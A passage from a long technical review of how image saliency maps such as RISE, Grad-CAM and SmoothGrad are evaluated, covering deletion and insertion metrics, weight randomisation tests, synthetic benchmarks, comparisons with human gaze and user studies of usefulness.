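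The order of removal had a large effect on the ranking. When pixels were replaced with the mean colour, multiplying the gradient by the input gave the best maps if the most important pixels were removed first and the worst if the least important were removed first. The edge detector was among the best when the least important pixels were removed first. It gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. Maps with negative values did worse than a random order in this test, partly because their most negative pixels were removed first.

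A third metric was the correlation between each pixel's value in the map and the drop in the score when that pixel alone was hidden. This metric's correlation with the test that removes the most important pixels first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Two versions of that removal test with different fills agreed more closely, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.77.

### When smoothness decides the result

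Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight methods on ImageNet photos, including RISE and sliding-window occlusion. They also blurred the maps of two gradient methods and retested them. The results below are for ResNet50. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for the other three measures.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Average drop |
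|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 14.0% |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 94.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 96.9% |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 | 45.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 97.0% |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 | 49.1% |

RISE had the best insertion score of the eight methods, but occlusion beat it on deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues and Englebert and colleagues both found the reverse for deletion. Different occlusion settings may explain this, since a smaller patch gives a more detailed map. Because both tests used the mean colour, we can subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get the SRG, which is 0.508 for RISE and 0.413 for occlusion. RISE therefore does better overall if both tests count equally.

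Blurring the maps improved the insertion scores of both gradient methods but worsened their deletion scores, which more than doubled for integrated gradients. Average drop improved a lot because it multiplies the photo by the map, and a map with high values at only a few pixels darkens most of the photo. So whether a smooth map scores better than a speckled one depends partly on which test the researcher reports.

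Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that insertion and deletion reward opposite things. Part of their evidence is that a map's insertion and deletion results had a correlation across photos of between −0.64 and −0.72 for every method, after they adjusted the scales so that higher was better on both. But a negative correlation could appear even if the two tests agreed perfectly about the maps. Suppose two photos have equally good maps, and the model's score is 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If the curves have the same shape, the first photo might have an insertion score of 0.6 and a deletion score of 0.15, and the second 0.2 and 0.05. The first map then looks better on insertion and worse on deletion, where a lower raw score is better, only because the model was more confident about the first photo.

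A comparison between methods avoids this problem and better supports the conclusion. The four methods with coarse maps (RISE, Grad-CAM and two others) ranked in the top four on insertion and the bottom four on deletion.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, repeated the tests of Tomsett and colleagues with more metrics and eight image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used 256 correctly classified images from each collection. Most metrics correlated weakly with one another, and most ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. Versions of the same metric with different fills agreed better. On ImageNet, the correlations between three versions of deletion ranged from 0.75 to 0.87.

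They also found strong negative correlations between the two removal orders, but took them as a sign that the orders give largely redundant information, so a tester could save time by running only one. The example with the wheels and the headlight suggests this would be a mistake, because the best ranking for one order was not the best for the other.

Rankings also changed between datasets. By most metrics, DeepSHAP, a slower method based on DeepLIFT, did better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet photos. But DeepLIFT did better on a majority of handwritten digits by almost all metrics. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend testing saliency methods on the data and model they will be used with.

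### Open choices or bad measurements?

Some researchers conclude from such results that the metrics don't work. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who wrote in a 2025 study that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

Shanklin and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. They rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts:

1. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model.
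2. The assessment is a rule for judging each of the model's responses.
3. The aggregation combines those judgements into one number.

The test of Samek and colleagues compares a photo with copies in which more and more of the top-ranked regions are scrambled, measures the drop in the score for each copy, and averages the drops. Insertion uses different comparisons and counts a high score as good. Infidelity measures how well the map predicts each drop.

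A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but a heat map comes with no statement to check for accuracy. A reader may take it to mean that the model needs the red region, that the red region is enough by itself, or that the colours predict how far the score would fall. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because each one assumes a different reading. If so, the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for.

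They illustrate this with the notices in which US lenders explain why they refused credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for such notices, assigns 2 to each of the first two factors. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and enquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4. If the notice is meant to help people find errors in their records, it leaves out the most useful entries.

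This explains the example with the wheels and the headlight well. Its scores contain no noise and the model doesn't react oddly to a hole in the photo, so better measurement couldn't make the two measures agree. An engineer needs comprehensiveness to find out whether the model still works when a headlight is broken, and sufficiency to find out whether a wheel alone can trigger the label.

But it doesn't explain everything. In the MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, black patches made good maps score about the same as a random order, and it is hard to think of a purpose that fill would suit. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the fill is a legitimate choice or a source of measurement error, and say the answer may depend on the setting. So the complaint about reliability still holds when one measure, applied to one question, gives different results because of an incidental detail.

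### Randomising the model's weights

A test with a known answer would help identify bad measurements. Adebayo and colleagues proposed one in 2018 that needs no labels. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, makes a new saliency map for the same photo, and computes its rank correlation with the original map. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

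Gevaert and colleagues ran this test on all eight collections and counted an absolute correlation above 0.2 as a failure. Guided backpropagation had high correlations throughout, while plain gradients and integrated gradients passed. Two newer methods, XRAI and ScoreCAM, failed on many collections, although their developers had reported that they passed. XRAI's developers had tested it only on handwritten digits, where it also passed here, and ScoreCAM's developers had only inspected the maps by eye.

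Passing the test means little, because pure noise passes easily. Gevaert and colleagues cite work showing that the test can favour noisy maps for this reason, and a simple calculation suggests that it also puts smooth maps at a disadvantage. Two unrelated maps with n independent values typically have a rank correlation of about 1/√(n − 1) in either direction. For a speckled map with 50,176 independent pixels, that is 0.004. A RISE map has roughly 49 independent values, one for each grid cell, which gives 0.14. The correlation would therefore exceed 0.2 in either direction by chance for about one photo in six.

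Uneven coverage could cause another problem for RISE. A network with random weights may give nearly the same score to every masked photo, and its map then mostly shows how often the masks revealed each pixel. If the tester uses the same masks for both networks, this pattern appears in both maps and raises the correlation between them. Gevaert and colleagues didn't include RISE or sliding-window occlusion, so it's unclear how much these effects matter in practice.

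### Mosaics of several photos

Another approach is to build an image in which the location of the evidence is known. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) describes a test that arranges four photos in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained. The Focus score is the share of the map's positive importance that falls on those two photos. It assumes that evidence for a class lies mainly in the photos of that class.

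*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows how the assumption can fail. In one mosaic with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog influenced the score for the first. A map that marked both dogs might have been faithful, but the test would have counted the marks on the second dog as an error.

They therefore changed the network to guarantee that the assumption was true. In their version, DiFull, each photo passes through the network separately and has its own final classifier. The other three photos can't affect that classifier's score, so any importance a map assigns to them is wrong. A perfect map has a localisation score of 1, and a map that spreads importance evenly over the mosaic scores 0.25.

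Occlusion with a 16×16 patch was nearly perfect on DiFull, while RISE did poorly there and in every other version of the test. Occlusion's success follows almost automatically from the design, because hiding part of a disconnected photo leaves the score exactly the same. Gradient methods were nearly perfect for a similar reason. The test only penalizes importance assigned to the wrong photo, so a map that highlighted an irrelevant corner of the right one would get a perfect score.

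Rao and colleagues attribute RISE's failure to its random masks, because pixels in the wrong photo receive credit when they share a mask with pixels in the right one. This effect should average out with enough masks, and six times as many should cut sampling errors by more than half. But they used 1,000 masks and found similar results with 6,000 in a subset of their experiments.

Part of the problem may be that RISE gives irrelevant pixels the average score instead of zero. Suppose a mask shows or hides each photo in the mosaic with equal probability, and the score is 0.9 when the first photo is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. With unlimited masks, RISE gives the first photo 0.90 and each of the others 0.50. The ranking is exactly right, but the localisation score is only

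0.90 / (0.90 + 3 × 0.50) = 0.375.

If the software subtracted the average score from the map first, the result would be 1. So a poor localisation score may reflect the zero point of the RISE scale more than the order of the pixels. Deletion and insertion don't have this problem because they use only the order. But Rao and colleagues also describe the RISE maps as noisy for about half of the mosaics, which an offset can't explain.

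They also found that blurring integrated gradients maps with a window up to 257 pixels wide greatly improved their localisation for the VGG19 network in ordinary mosaics, where all four photos can affect the score. In DiFull, the blur made localisation slightly worse by spreading importance across the borders between photos. The correct answer in a mosaic is a whole photo 224 pixels wide, so blurring can raise the localisation score by averaging out noise, while the loss of detail inside the photo hardly lowers it.

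### Planting the evidence

With synthetic images, a tester can locate the evidence more precisely than with a mosaic. In CLEVR-XAI, as Vandersmissen and Oramas describe it, a model answers questions about a computer-generated scene, and the tester checks whether the map highlights the object the question is about. This check still assumes that the model used the right object.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset that relies less on this assumption. It has 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the images are computer-generated, the tester can render a bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a grey patch. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered birds are not off-distribution.

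Hesse and colleagues measure how much each part matters by removing it and recording how far the raw output for the species falls. They then compare the ranking of parts by these drops with the map's ranking by importance. Other tests remove or keep all the parts that the map marks as important and check whether the predicted species changes. These tests closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency but don't require choosing a fill.

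Hesse and colleagues tested RISE on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Coarse methods such as RISE and Grad-CAM tended to miss important parts. They suggest this is because the parts are fairly small and the maps locate things poorly. We would expect this of RISE, because its mask cells may be larger than a beak. How RISE compared with other methods also varied by network. None of the methods was good at ranking the parts by importance.

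The comparison did not include sliding-window occlusion, which would have had an advantage because the reference itself comes from a form of hard occlusion, removing one part at a time with a perfect fill. The reference therefore has the same weakness as occlusion when evidence is redundant, such as when a beak and a tail are each enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test treats the model as if it processed each part separately. So even with planted evidence, the "known answer" depends on one of the choices that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

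Gevaert and colleagues altered real photos with an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the model's answer, and measured how well the map's most important pixels overlapped with it. Coarse maps tended to do better than finely detailed ones, the opposite of the result for small bird parts. Coarse maps may have done better because the test counts the whole patch as important, when only some of its pixels may have changed the answer. The results correlated very little with those of the weight randomisation test, although both tests make a known change and check whether the map reflects it.

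### How far toy data transfers

Hesse and colleagues say that their birds don't capture all the difficulties of natural images, and recommend using them alongside tests on real photos. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which hardly affected the results because the networks learned to ignore them. This is some evidence that the birds' lack of visual realism doesn't distort the results, but a network trained on real photos often does use the background, and it rarely relies on five separate parts.

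In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues generated simple images by rule so that they would know the correct saliency maps. The approach only worked with very simple models, and the results did not predict what they later found with more complex models and data. XRAI's success in the weight randomisation test on handwritten digits also didn't carry over to other data.

A failure on toy data is more informative than a success, if the test is fair to the method. If RISE misses a beak in a clean computer-generated image, it will probably also miss small evidence in a cluttered photo, because its cell size limits it in both. Its low score on the mosaics is weaker evidence, because a constant added to every pixel could explain much of the low score.

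## Do smooth, noise-free maps match human explanations better?

Smooth, noise-free maps often match human explanations better, but partly because researchers usually blur human gaze maps before using them. A blurred saliency map can therefore score well even when it marks slightly the wrong place. The evidence that removing noise improves the match is somewhat stronger than the evidence for smoothing. In either case, a closer match with people makes a map more plausible, but some of the maps that look most human do badly on tests of faithfulness.

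*FovEx* (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024) describes RISE's maps as noise-free and measures how closely various saliency maps follow human gaze. Other researchers compare maps with boxes drawn around objects, or with regions that people selected by hand. Others show people only the parts of a photo that a map ranks highest and record whether they can still recognise the object. Few of these studies ask people to explain anything, so "human explanation" usually means where people looked or what they marked.

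### Pointing at the object

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box around the object. Accuracy is the percentage of hits, averaged over object categories. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE on VOC and COCO, two collections of photos with labelled objects. For the other methods, they used figures that an earlier paper had reported for the same networks.

| Network and photos | RISE | CAM | c-MWP | Deconvolution |
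|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.3 | – | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| VGG16, COCO | 50.7 | – | 49.6 | 38.6 |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.9 | 90.6 | 89.2 | 73.0 |
| ResNet50, COCO | 55.6 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 38.2 |

CAM (class activation mapping), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, gives similarly coarse maps but doesn't work on VGG16. c-MWP passes importance back through the network using a winner-take-all rule. Deconvolution is an early method that traces a network's activity back to the pixels. RISE clearly won on VGG16 with VOC photos and came third on ResNet50, where CAM was best.

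Smoothness probably helps in this test because only the highest pixel counts, and in a speckled map that pixel may be a stray one in the background. Blurring moves the peak to wherever high values are densest, which is usually on the object. Photographers also tend to put the object near the middle, so a map with the same smooth bump in the centre of every photo would get many hits without using the model.

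Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a map that points accurately at an object may not show what causes the network's output. Sakowicz's results with irregular mask cells are consistent with this, since his maps did better than RISE's on deletion and insertion but pointed at the object slightly less often.

### Where people look when they explain

A box shows where an object is but not which parts of it people use. Qi and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 62 people as they looked at 160 images from 20 categories, such as zebra, harp and pizza. The first time they saw the images, they named the category aloud as soon as they recognised it. The second time, they saw the correct label and typed an explanation of why it applied, as if for a young child who didn't know the category.

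The researchers marked every point where someone's eyes had rested and blurred the marks into a heat map. They compared these heat maps with three kinds of saliency map for a ResNet50 network: RISE, PCB-RISE (which corrects for uneven coverage) and Grad-CAM. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional to each other, and KL divergence, which treats the maps as probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical.

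PCB-RISE was closest to human gaze, followed by RISE and then Grad-CAM. The order was the same for both tasks and both measures. The choice of method had a large effect, with a partial η² of 0.63 for cosine similarity and 0.53 for KL divergence. (Partial η² is the share of the variation due to one factor after setting aside the variation due to the others.)

Some people focused on part of the object, while others explored the image more widely. All three kinds of saliency map were closer to gaze during explanation than during naming, especially for the explorers. Two computer vision experts rated the explorers' explanations as more useful for teaching a beginner (4.4 against 3.7 out of 7). But people who read the explanations without seeing the images guessed the category correctly more often from the focused group's texts (63% against 53%). So a map could match one good human explanation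 and not another.

The closer match with explanation may also be due to the number of fixations. People named the objects in about a second, which left time for only a few fixations, so the gaze maps from that task contain less data. Explorers also made more fixations than focused people. A broad saliency map tends to look more like a gaze map with many scattered fixations than one with a few, whatever the person was doing.

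### Cause and effect, or less noise?

Qi and colleagues suggest that RISE succeeds because of what it marks, rather than because of smoothness. RISE marks regions that change the output when hidden, whereas Grad-CAM marks internal features associated with a high class score. Psychologists have found that human explanations emphasise causes that others can observe, so maps based on visible cause and effect may resemble those explanations more closely.

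This is possible, but the experiment compared only one family of perturbation methods with one gradient method, and they differ in other ways. For example, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, while RISE gives most pixels at least some importance. KL divergence heavily penalises zeros in a map where people looked, which could put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage even if it highlighted the right evidence.

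Smoothness probably does not explain why Grad-CAM came last. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM enlarges a 7×7 grid, the same size as RISE's usual grid, so its maps should be about as smooth as RISE's.

Cause and effect also cannot explain why PCB-RISE's maps were closer to human gaze than ordinary RISE's, because both methods hide regions in the same way and PCB-RISE's correction only removes noise. This is fairly direct evidence for the "noise-free" half of the claim.

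As a control, Qi and colleagues also compared outlines that people had drawn around the objects with the explorers' gaze during explanation, which was the gaze closest to the saliency maps. The outlines matched this gaze much better than Grad-CAM did, about as well as RISE and less well than PCB-RISE. In cosine similarity, the outlines scored higher than Grad-CAM by about 1.05 standard deviations of the differences across images, and PCB-RISE scored higher than the outlines by about 0.45.

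Qi and colleagues conclude that PCB-RISE's advantage can't come entirely from covering the object. They may be right, but the outlines had sharp edges, unlike the gaze maps. A fairer control would have blurred the outlines by the same amount as the gaze data.

The control also shows that a good match reveals little about a network, since an outline containing no information about ResNet50 did about as well as RISE. In *HSI*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) built the human saliency benchmark (HSB) from eye tracking and a crowdsourcing experiment, then trained a network to imitate the human maps so that others could grade saliency methods without collecting new data. Qi and colleagues report that its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with human maps on validation images. The network works from the image, so it would produce the same map for two classifiers that relied on different parts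 of that image. That makes it a useful standard for plausibility, but its own maps would score very well without explaining either classifier.

### Blurred maps against blurred gaze

It makes sense to blur gaze data because eye trackers are imprecise and people see a small area around each fixation clearly. Qi and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of half a degree of visual angle, or about 4 to 5% of the frame's width and height. In RISE with a 7×7 grid, the credit from each cell fades to zero over a seventh of the photo in each direction. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6%, so the human maps and the RISE maps were about equally blurred before the comparison.

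A small example shows what this can do to a score. Suppose a person looks at pixel 5 in a row of nine, and the researcher blurs that fixation into the values 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0. A sharp saliency map marks a single pixel, and a blurred one has the same shape as the human map. Each is either centred on pixel 5 or one pixel off. The table compares them using three common measures:

- Correlation compares the saliency map with the blurred human map.
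- Normalised scanpath similarity (NSS) rescales the saliency map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then takes its average value at the points where people looked.
- The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the map ranks a fixated pixel above another pixel chosen at random, with ties counting as half.

| Saliency map | Correlation | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, correct pixel | 0.67 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
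| Blurred, correct pixel | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Sharp, one pixel off | 0.34 | −0.35 | 0.44 |
| Blurred, one pixel off | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The blurred map in the wrong place has a higher correlation score than the sharp map in the right place. When both maps are in the right place, the sharp one has a much higher NSS, while AUC doesn't distinguish between them. When the maps are slightly misplaced, the blurred one scores higher on all three measures.

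The same pattern holds with many viewers. Let p be the probability that a fixation lands on each pixel. NSS is highest on average for a map proportional to p. Correlation is highest for p after the researcher's blur, because the human map approaches this blurred version as the number of fixations grows. AUC is highest for any map that ranks the pixels in the same order as p. In general, no single map is best on all three, so the choice of measure partly determines how much smoothness raises a method's score.

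Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, found a more extreme disagreement in real data. They compared gaze with saliency maps from three kinds of network on bird photos, chest X-rays and pictures of facial expressions. For Vision Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, some maps overlapped almost completely with the human maps but had almost no correlation with them. Enough smoothing makes any map nearly uniform, and a nearly uniform map could produce this result because it covers everywhere people looked without favouring those places.

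### Giving every method its best blur

One way to reduce this problem is to blur each saliency map by the amount that suits it best. Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* because their maps varied so much in smoothness. For each combination of network and method, they searched for the Gaussian blur that gave the highest average correlation with human maps of 25 images.

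Langlois and colleagues used human data from six tasks. In the one closest to an explanation, 225 people rated small circular patches of an image for how informative or recognisable they were, on a scale from 1 to 6. Each image had 144 patches, and nine people rated each patch. In two other tasks, people tried to notice when a dot had moved or to remember its position. The last three tasks used existing eye-tracking data from free viewing and two kinds of search. Correlations between the six kinds of human map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, so they also computed a weighted combination that captured what the six had in common.

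With the best blur applied for each method, maps based on guided backpropagation matched the human maps better than the coarse maps of Grad-CAM and related methods. The best combination, guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad on AlexNet, reached a correlation of 0.71 with the combined human map. For the separate tasks, the highest correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.65.

With so few images, the blur could have been overfitted. The paper's appendix describes a check in which the researchers fitted the blur on 12 images and tested it on the other 13, repeating this a hundred times. The best method's average correlation was 0.711 on the images used for fitting and 0.710 on the rest.

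Once the detailed maps had also been blurred, they matched human explanations better than the coarse, smooth ones did. This suggests that a map's original smoothness is a poor guide to whether it marks the places people find informative. But the procedure somewhat favored detailed methods, because a blur can smooth a detailed map but can't add detail to a smooth one. The comparison also left out both RISE and hard occlusion. Qi and colleagues included RISE, but they compared the saliency maps without fitting a blur to each. None of these studies compared soft random masks with hard occlusion under equal blur, which would test the claim about RISE directly.

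Guided backpropagation, the winning method, is also a strange choice as an explanation. It fails Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomisation test because its maps change little when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. Much of what it marks must therefore come from the photo and the network's structure, and people may be drawn to the same visible edges and details. According to the appendix, two algorithms that predict human attention without a trained classifier did about as well as the best saliency maps.

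### Recognising what a map leaves visible

Experiments with masked photos test whether people can recognise what a saliency map leaves visible, which avoids the problem of comparing two blurred maps. In *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kashef Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) started with 200 photos of objects from ten categories. They made maps with ten methods, including occlusion, and kept only the pixels each map ranked highest.

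They reasoned that two systems relying on similar evidence should find the same masked photos easy or hard. They first tested this on pairs of networks, where they could also compare the saliency maps directly. Ranking the methods by how similarly the two networks performed on the masked photos gave a similar order to comparing the maps, with a correlation of about 0.7. This made it reasonable to try the approach on people, whose saliency maps can't be computed from gradients.

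A pool of 300 people then identified objects in the masked photos. Human and network accuracy matched best for SmoothGrad on VGG-16, with a rank correlation of 0.45. This fits the idea that removing noise brings a map closer to what people use, and it agrees with Langlois and colleagues, whose best method also used SmoothGrad.

The support is modest, though. The correlation of 0.45 is the highest among many combinations of network and method, and the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues call the result a working hypothesis. The score depends on the network as well as the map. If the photos that are difficult for VGG-16 happen to be the ones that are difficult for people, it may score well with several different masks.

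Langlois and colleagues tested more directly whether saliency maps mark the parts of an image that help people recognise it. They turned the 25 images grey, used a saliency map to hide about half of each one, and showed the result for about 200 milliseconds. Participants then picked the best description from a list. For all three methods tested, they did better when the mask came from the same image than when it came from a different one. Masks from guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad helped more than masks from Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, another coarse method, on the same network. The maps had again been given their best blur first, so the advantage wasn't due to one method being smoother by default.

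### The choice of human task

The answer also depends on how researchers measure what people consider important. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) used three methods with the same 25 people. They tracked participants' gaze while they sorted scenes into categories, asked them to look deliberately at the most relevant areas, and had them outline the most relevant area with a mouse. They compared the resulting human maps with Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network.

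For scenes defined by one object, such as a lighthouse or windmill, the drawings were most similar to Grad-CAM, and the two gaze tasks gave similar results. For offices and dining rooms, spontaneous gaze was the least similar. For deserts and wheat fields, all three kinds of human map matched Grad-CAM equally poorly.

Eye tracking and drawing each have their own errors. People can recognise a scene at a glance, so their later eye movements may have little to do with how they recognised it. They also tend to look at faces, at the centre of a picture, and at places where an object might have been but wasn't. Drawing avoids these problems, but people may outline the whole object because they think the task requires it. For example, a person might recognise the car on a road from its front half but draw around the entire car.

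Most published comparisons use photos with one clear object, where results from different human tasks seem to agree best with each other and with the network. These findings may not apply to landscapes such as deserts, where it is hard to say which part of the sand identifies the scene.

### The most human map can be less faithful

FovEx, a method by Panda and colleagues, imitates human vision. It starts with a blurred photo and sharpens one soft-edged spot, as if someone were looking there. It uses gradients to move the spot to a position that helps the network recognise the class, then repeats the process to find more positions. The final map is the sum of Gaussian blobs placed at these positions. Researchers make gaze maps from human fixations in much the same way.

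*Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2024) compared FovEx with other methods on a vision transformer. The gaze data came from people who looked freely at 1,003 photos. The last column below is the insertion score minus the deletion score on 5,000 ImageNet photos. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | NSS with gaze | AUC with gaze | Insertion minus deletion |
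|---|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 0.716 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| RISE | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 0.620 | 0.670 | 0.474 |
| GAE | 0.412 | 0.688 | 0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.558 | 0.661 |
| Class embedding projection | 0.123 | 0.532 | 0.662 |

Meaningful perturbation is Fong and Vedaldi's search for a smooth mask. GAE and class embedding projection use the internals of transformers. FovEx matched gaze best on both NSS and AUC. RISE came second on NSS, where FovEx scored 14% higher, but only fourth on AUC, so how well it matches gaze depends on the measure.

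Among these six methods, those that matched gaze better by NSS tended to do worse on insertion minus deletion (rank correlation −0.83). The relationship may not hold in general, because there are only six methods and the two tests used different photos. Still, anyone who chose a method by its NSS would have passed over the two with the best combined scores.

Panda and colleagues emphasise that FovEx had the best insertion score, 0.840. Its deletion score was 0.240, worse than every other method except a baseline that explains a randomly chosen class. They attribute this to FovEx's search for regions that are enough to preserve the network's answer, which insertion rewards. Such a search can leave out redundant evidence, as with the car's two wheels.

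The maps that matched gaze poorly also had stray spots in the background. Panda and colleagues treat these spots as blemishes and cite research that links them to background patches that transformers reuse for internal computations. If that link holds, some of the spots may reflect how the network works. For example, a transformer might store something useful in an empty patch of sky that a person would never mark.

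Free viewing is also a weak stand-in for explanation, because nobody asked the viewers to identify anything. The results show that maps made of soft blobs can match where people look in a photo, but this is little evidence that the maps match the reasons people would give for a label.

### Teaching maps to look human

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested the effect of making saliency maps more like human gaze. Their method combines a network's internal activity with its gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but has eight adjustable numbers. Some set the width and strength of two Gaussian blurs, one for the gradients and one for the finished map. The others control how much positive and negative values count. Training adjusts these numbers to match the maps to human gaze as closely as possible, without changing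 the network.

For image classifiers, Liu and colleagues used gaze data from Qi and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies are not independent. Training raised the correlation with human maps for both networks they tested, to above 0.7 for gaze during explanation. But faithfulness fell slightly in most cases and improved only in the insertion score for Xception.

A likely reason is that people and the classifiers used different features. In Liu and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests, the human gaze maps themselves scored worse than Grad-CAM. Making a Grad-CAM map more like human gaze therefore moved it away from a map that already described the classifier better. Liu and colleagues also say that the final blur partly models the eye tracker's measurement noise. Copying that noise makes a map more similar to the gaze data but can't make it describe the classifier more accurately.

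The results were different for object detectors. Liu and colleagues recorded the gaze of 49 people searching for vehicles in one set of street scenes and 27 people in another. Human gaze maps got better insertion scores than existing saliency maps in most cases, although the viewers knew nothing about the detectors. Training on gaze improved plausibility and faithfulness, except for one detector's deletion score.

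The existing maps for detectors were much worse than those for classifiers. Some had grid-like patterns caused by how the detector divides up regions, and others broke into small fragments. Blurring could fix some of these flaws. The classifiers' maps had less noise to remove, so making them more like human explanations made them somewhat less accurate.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained settings on 5,000 COCO photos without retraining. They measured how much the detector's score changed, so higher values are better on both deletion and insertion. Their maps scored 0.756 on deletion and 0.133 on insertion, compared with 0.741 and 0.109 for Grad-CAM. A more detailed version of Grad-CAM, which the trained method builds on, scored only 0.521 and 0.004. The blurs probably account for part of that improvement, but the trained method also changes how positive and negative values count,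 and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Even for detectors, a map's resemblance to gaze was a poor guide to whether it was faithful for a particular photo. Liu and colleagues found that, before training, resemblance to gaze correlated with faithfulness across photos at 0.18 for one detector and 0.09 for the other when they measured faithfulness by insertion. When they used deletion, both correlations were close to zero.

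## Do maps with better scores help people more?

Saliency maps with better deletion or insertion scores aren't reliably more useful to people. In the user studies so far, whether a map helped depended heavily on the task, and for some tasks no kind of map helped. Asking people to rate maps is a poor substitute for these experiments, because a map's appearance affects the ratings.

### Predicting the model's answers

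*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured whether saliency maps help people predict a model's answers to new photos. Participants studied five photos with the model's answer to each, and most groups also saw a map for each photo. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photos without maps. Each participant did this three times. Leaving maps out of the test matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching anything about the model.

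The study recruited 1,150 people online, with about 30 in each group, and used three tasks:

- Wolves and huskies: the model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass.
- Leaves: the model sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so they had to notice details such as veins.
- Foxes: an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

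Half of the model's answers for the animals were wrong, so knowing the right answer didn't help. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests, in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

| Shown during learning | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Raw gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
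| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Hard occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The maps had a medium effect for wolves and huskies (η² = 0.089), a small effect for leaves (η² = 0.042) and no significant effect for foxes. Grad-CAM, hard occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for wolves and huskies, as were raw gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for leaves. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it helped on both tasks, although Grad-CAM had a higher average across the two.

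SmoothGrad and the raw gradient explain the same network, so comparing them shows the effect of removing noise. SmoothGrad added 8 points for wolves and huskies but almost nothing for leaves, probably because a speckled map can obscure large features, such as a patch of snow, but still show fine ones, such as leaf veins.

The study also compared usefulness with the deletion score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best on deletion. But the study tested only six methods per task, and the result might have been different with insertion, since Vandersmissen and Oramas found that coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's ranked at the top on insertion and at the bottom on deletion.

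*ConEx* (2026) is a counterexample. On bird photos with a ResNet, it reports that its own concept-based maps had the best insertion and deletion scores of nine methods, at 59.5% and 8.2%, compared with 54.7% and 13.3% for RISE. They also came first on all four of the paper's measures of understandability. This doesn't show that better scores cause better understanding, since building maps from concepts could improve both.

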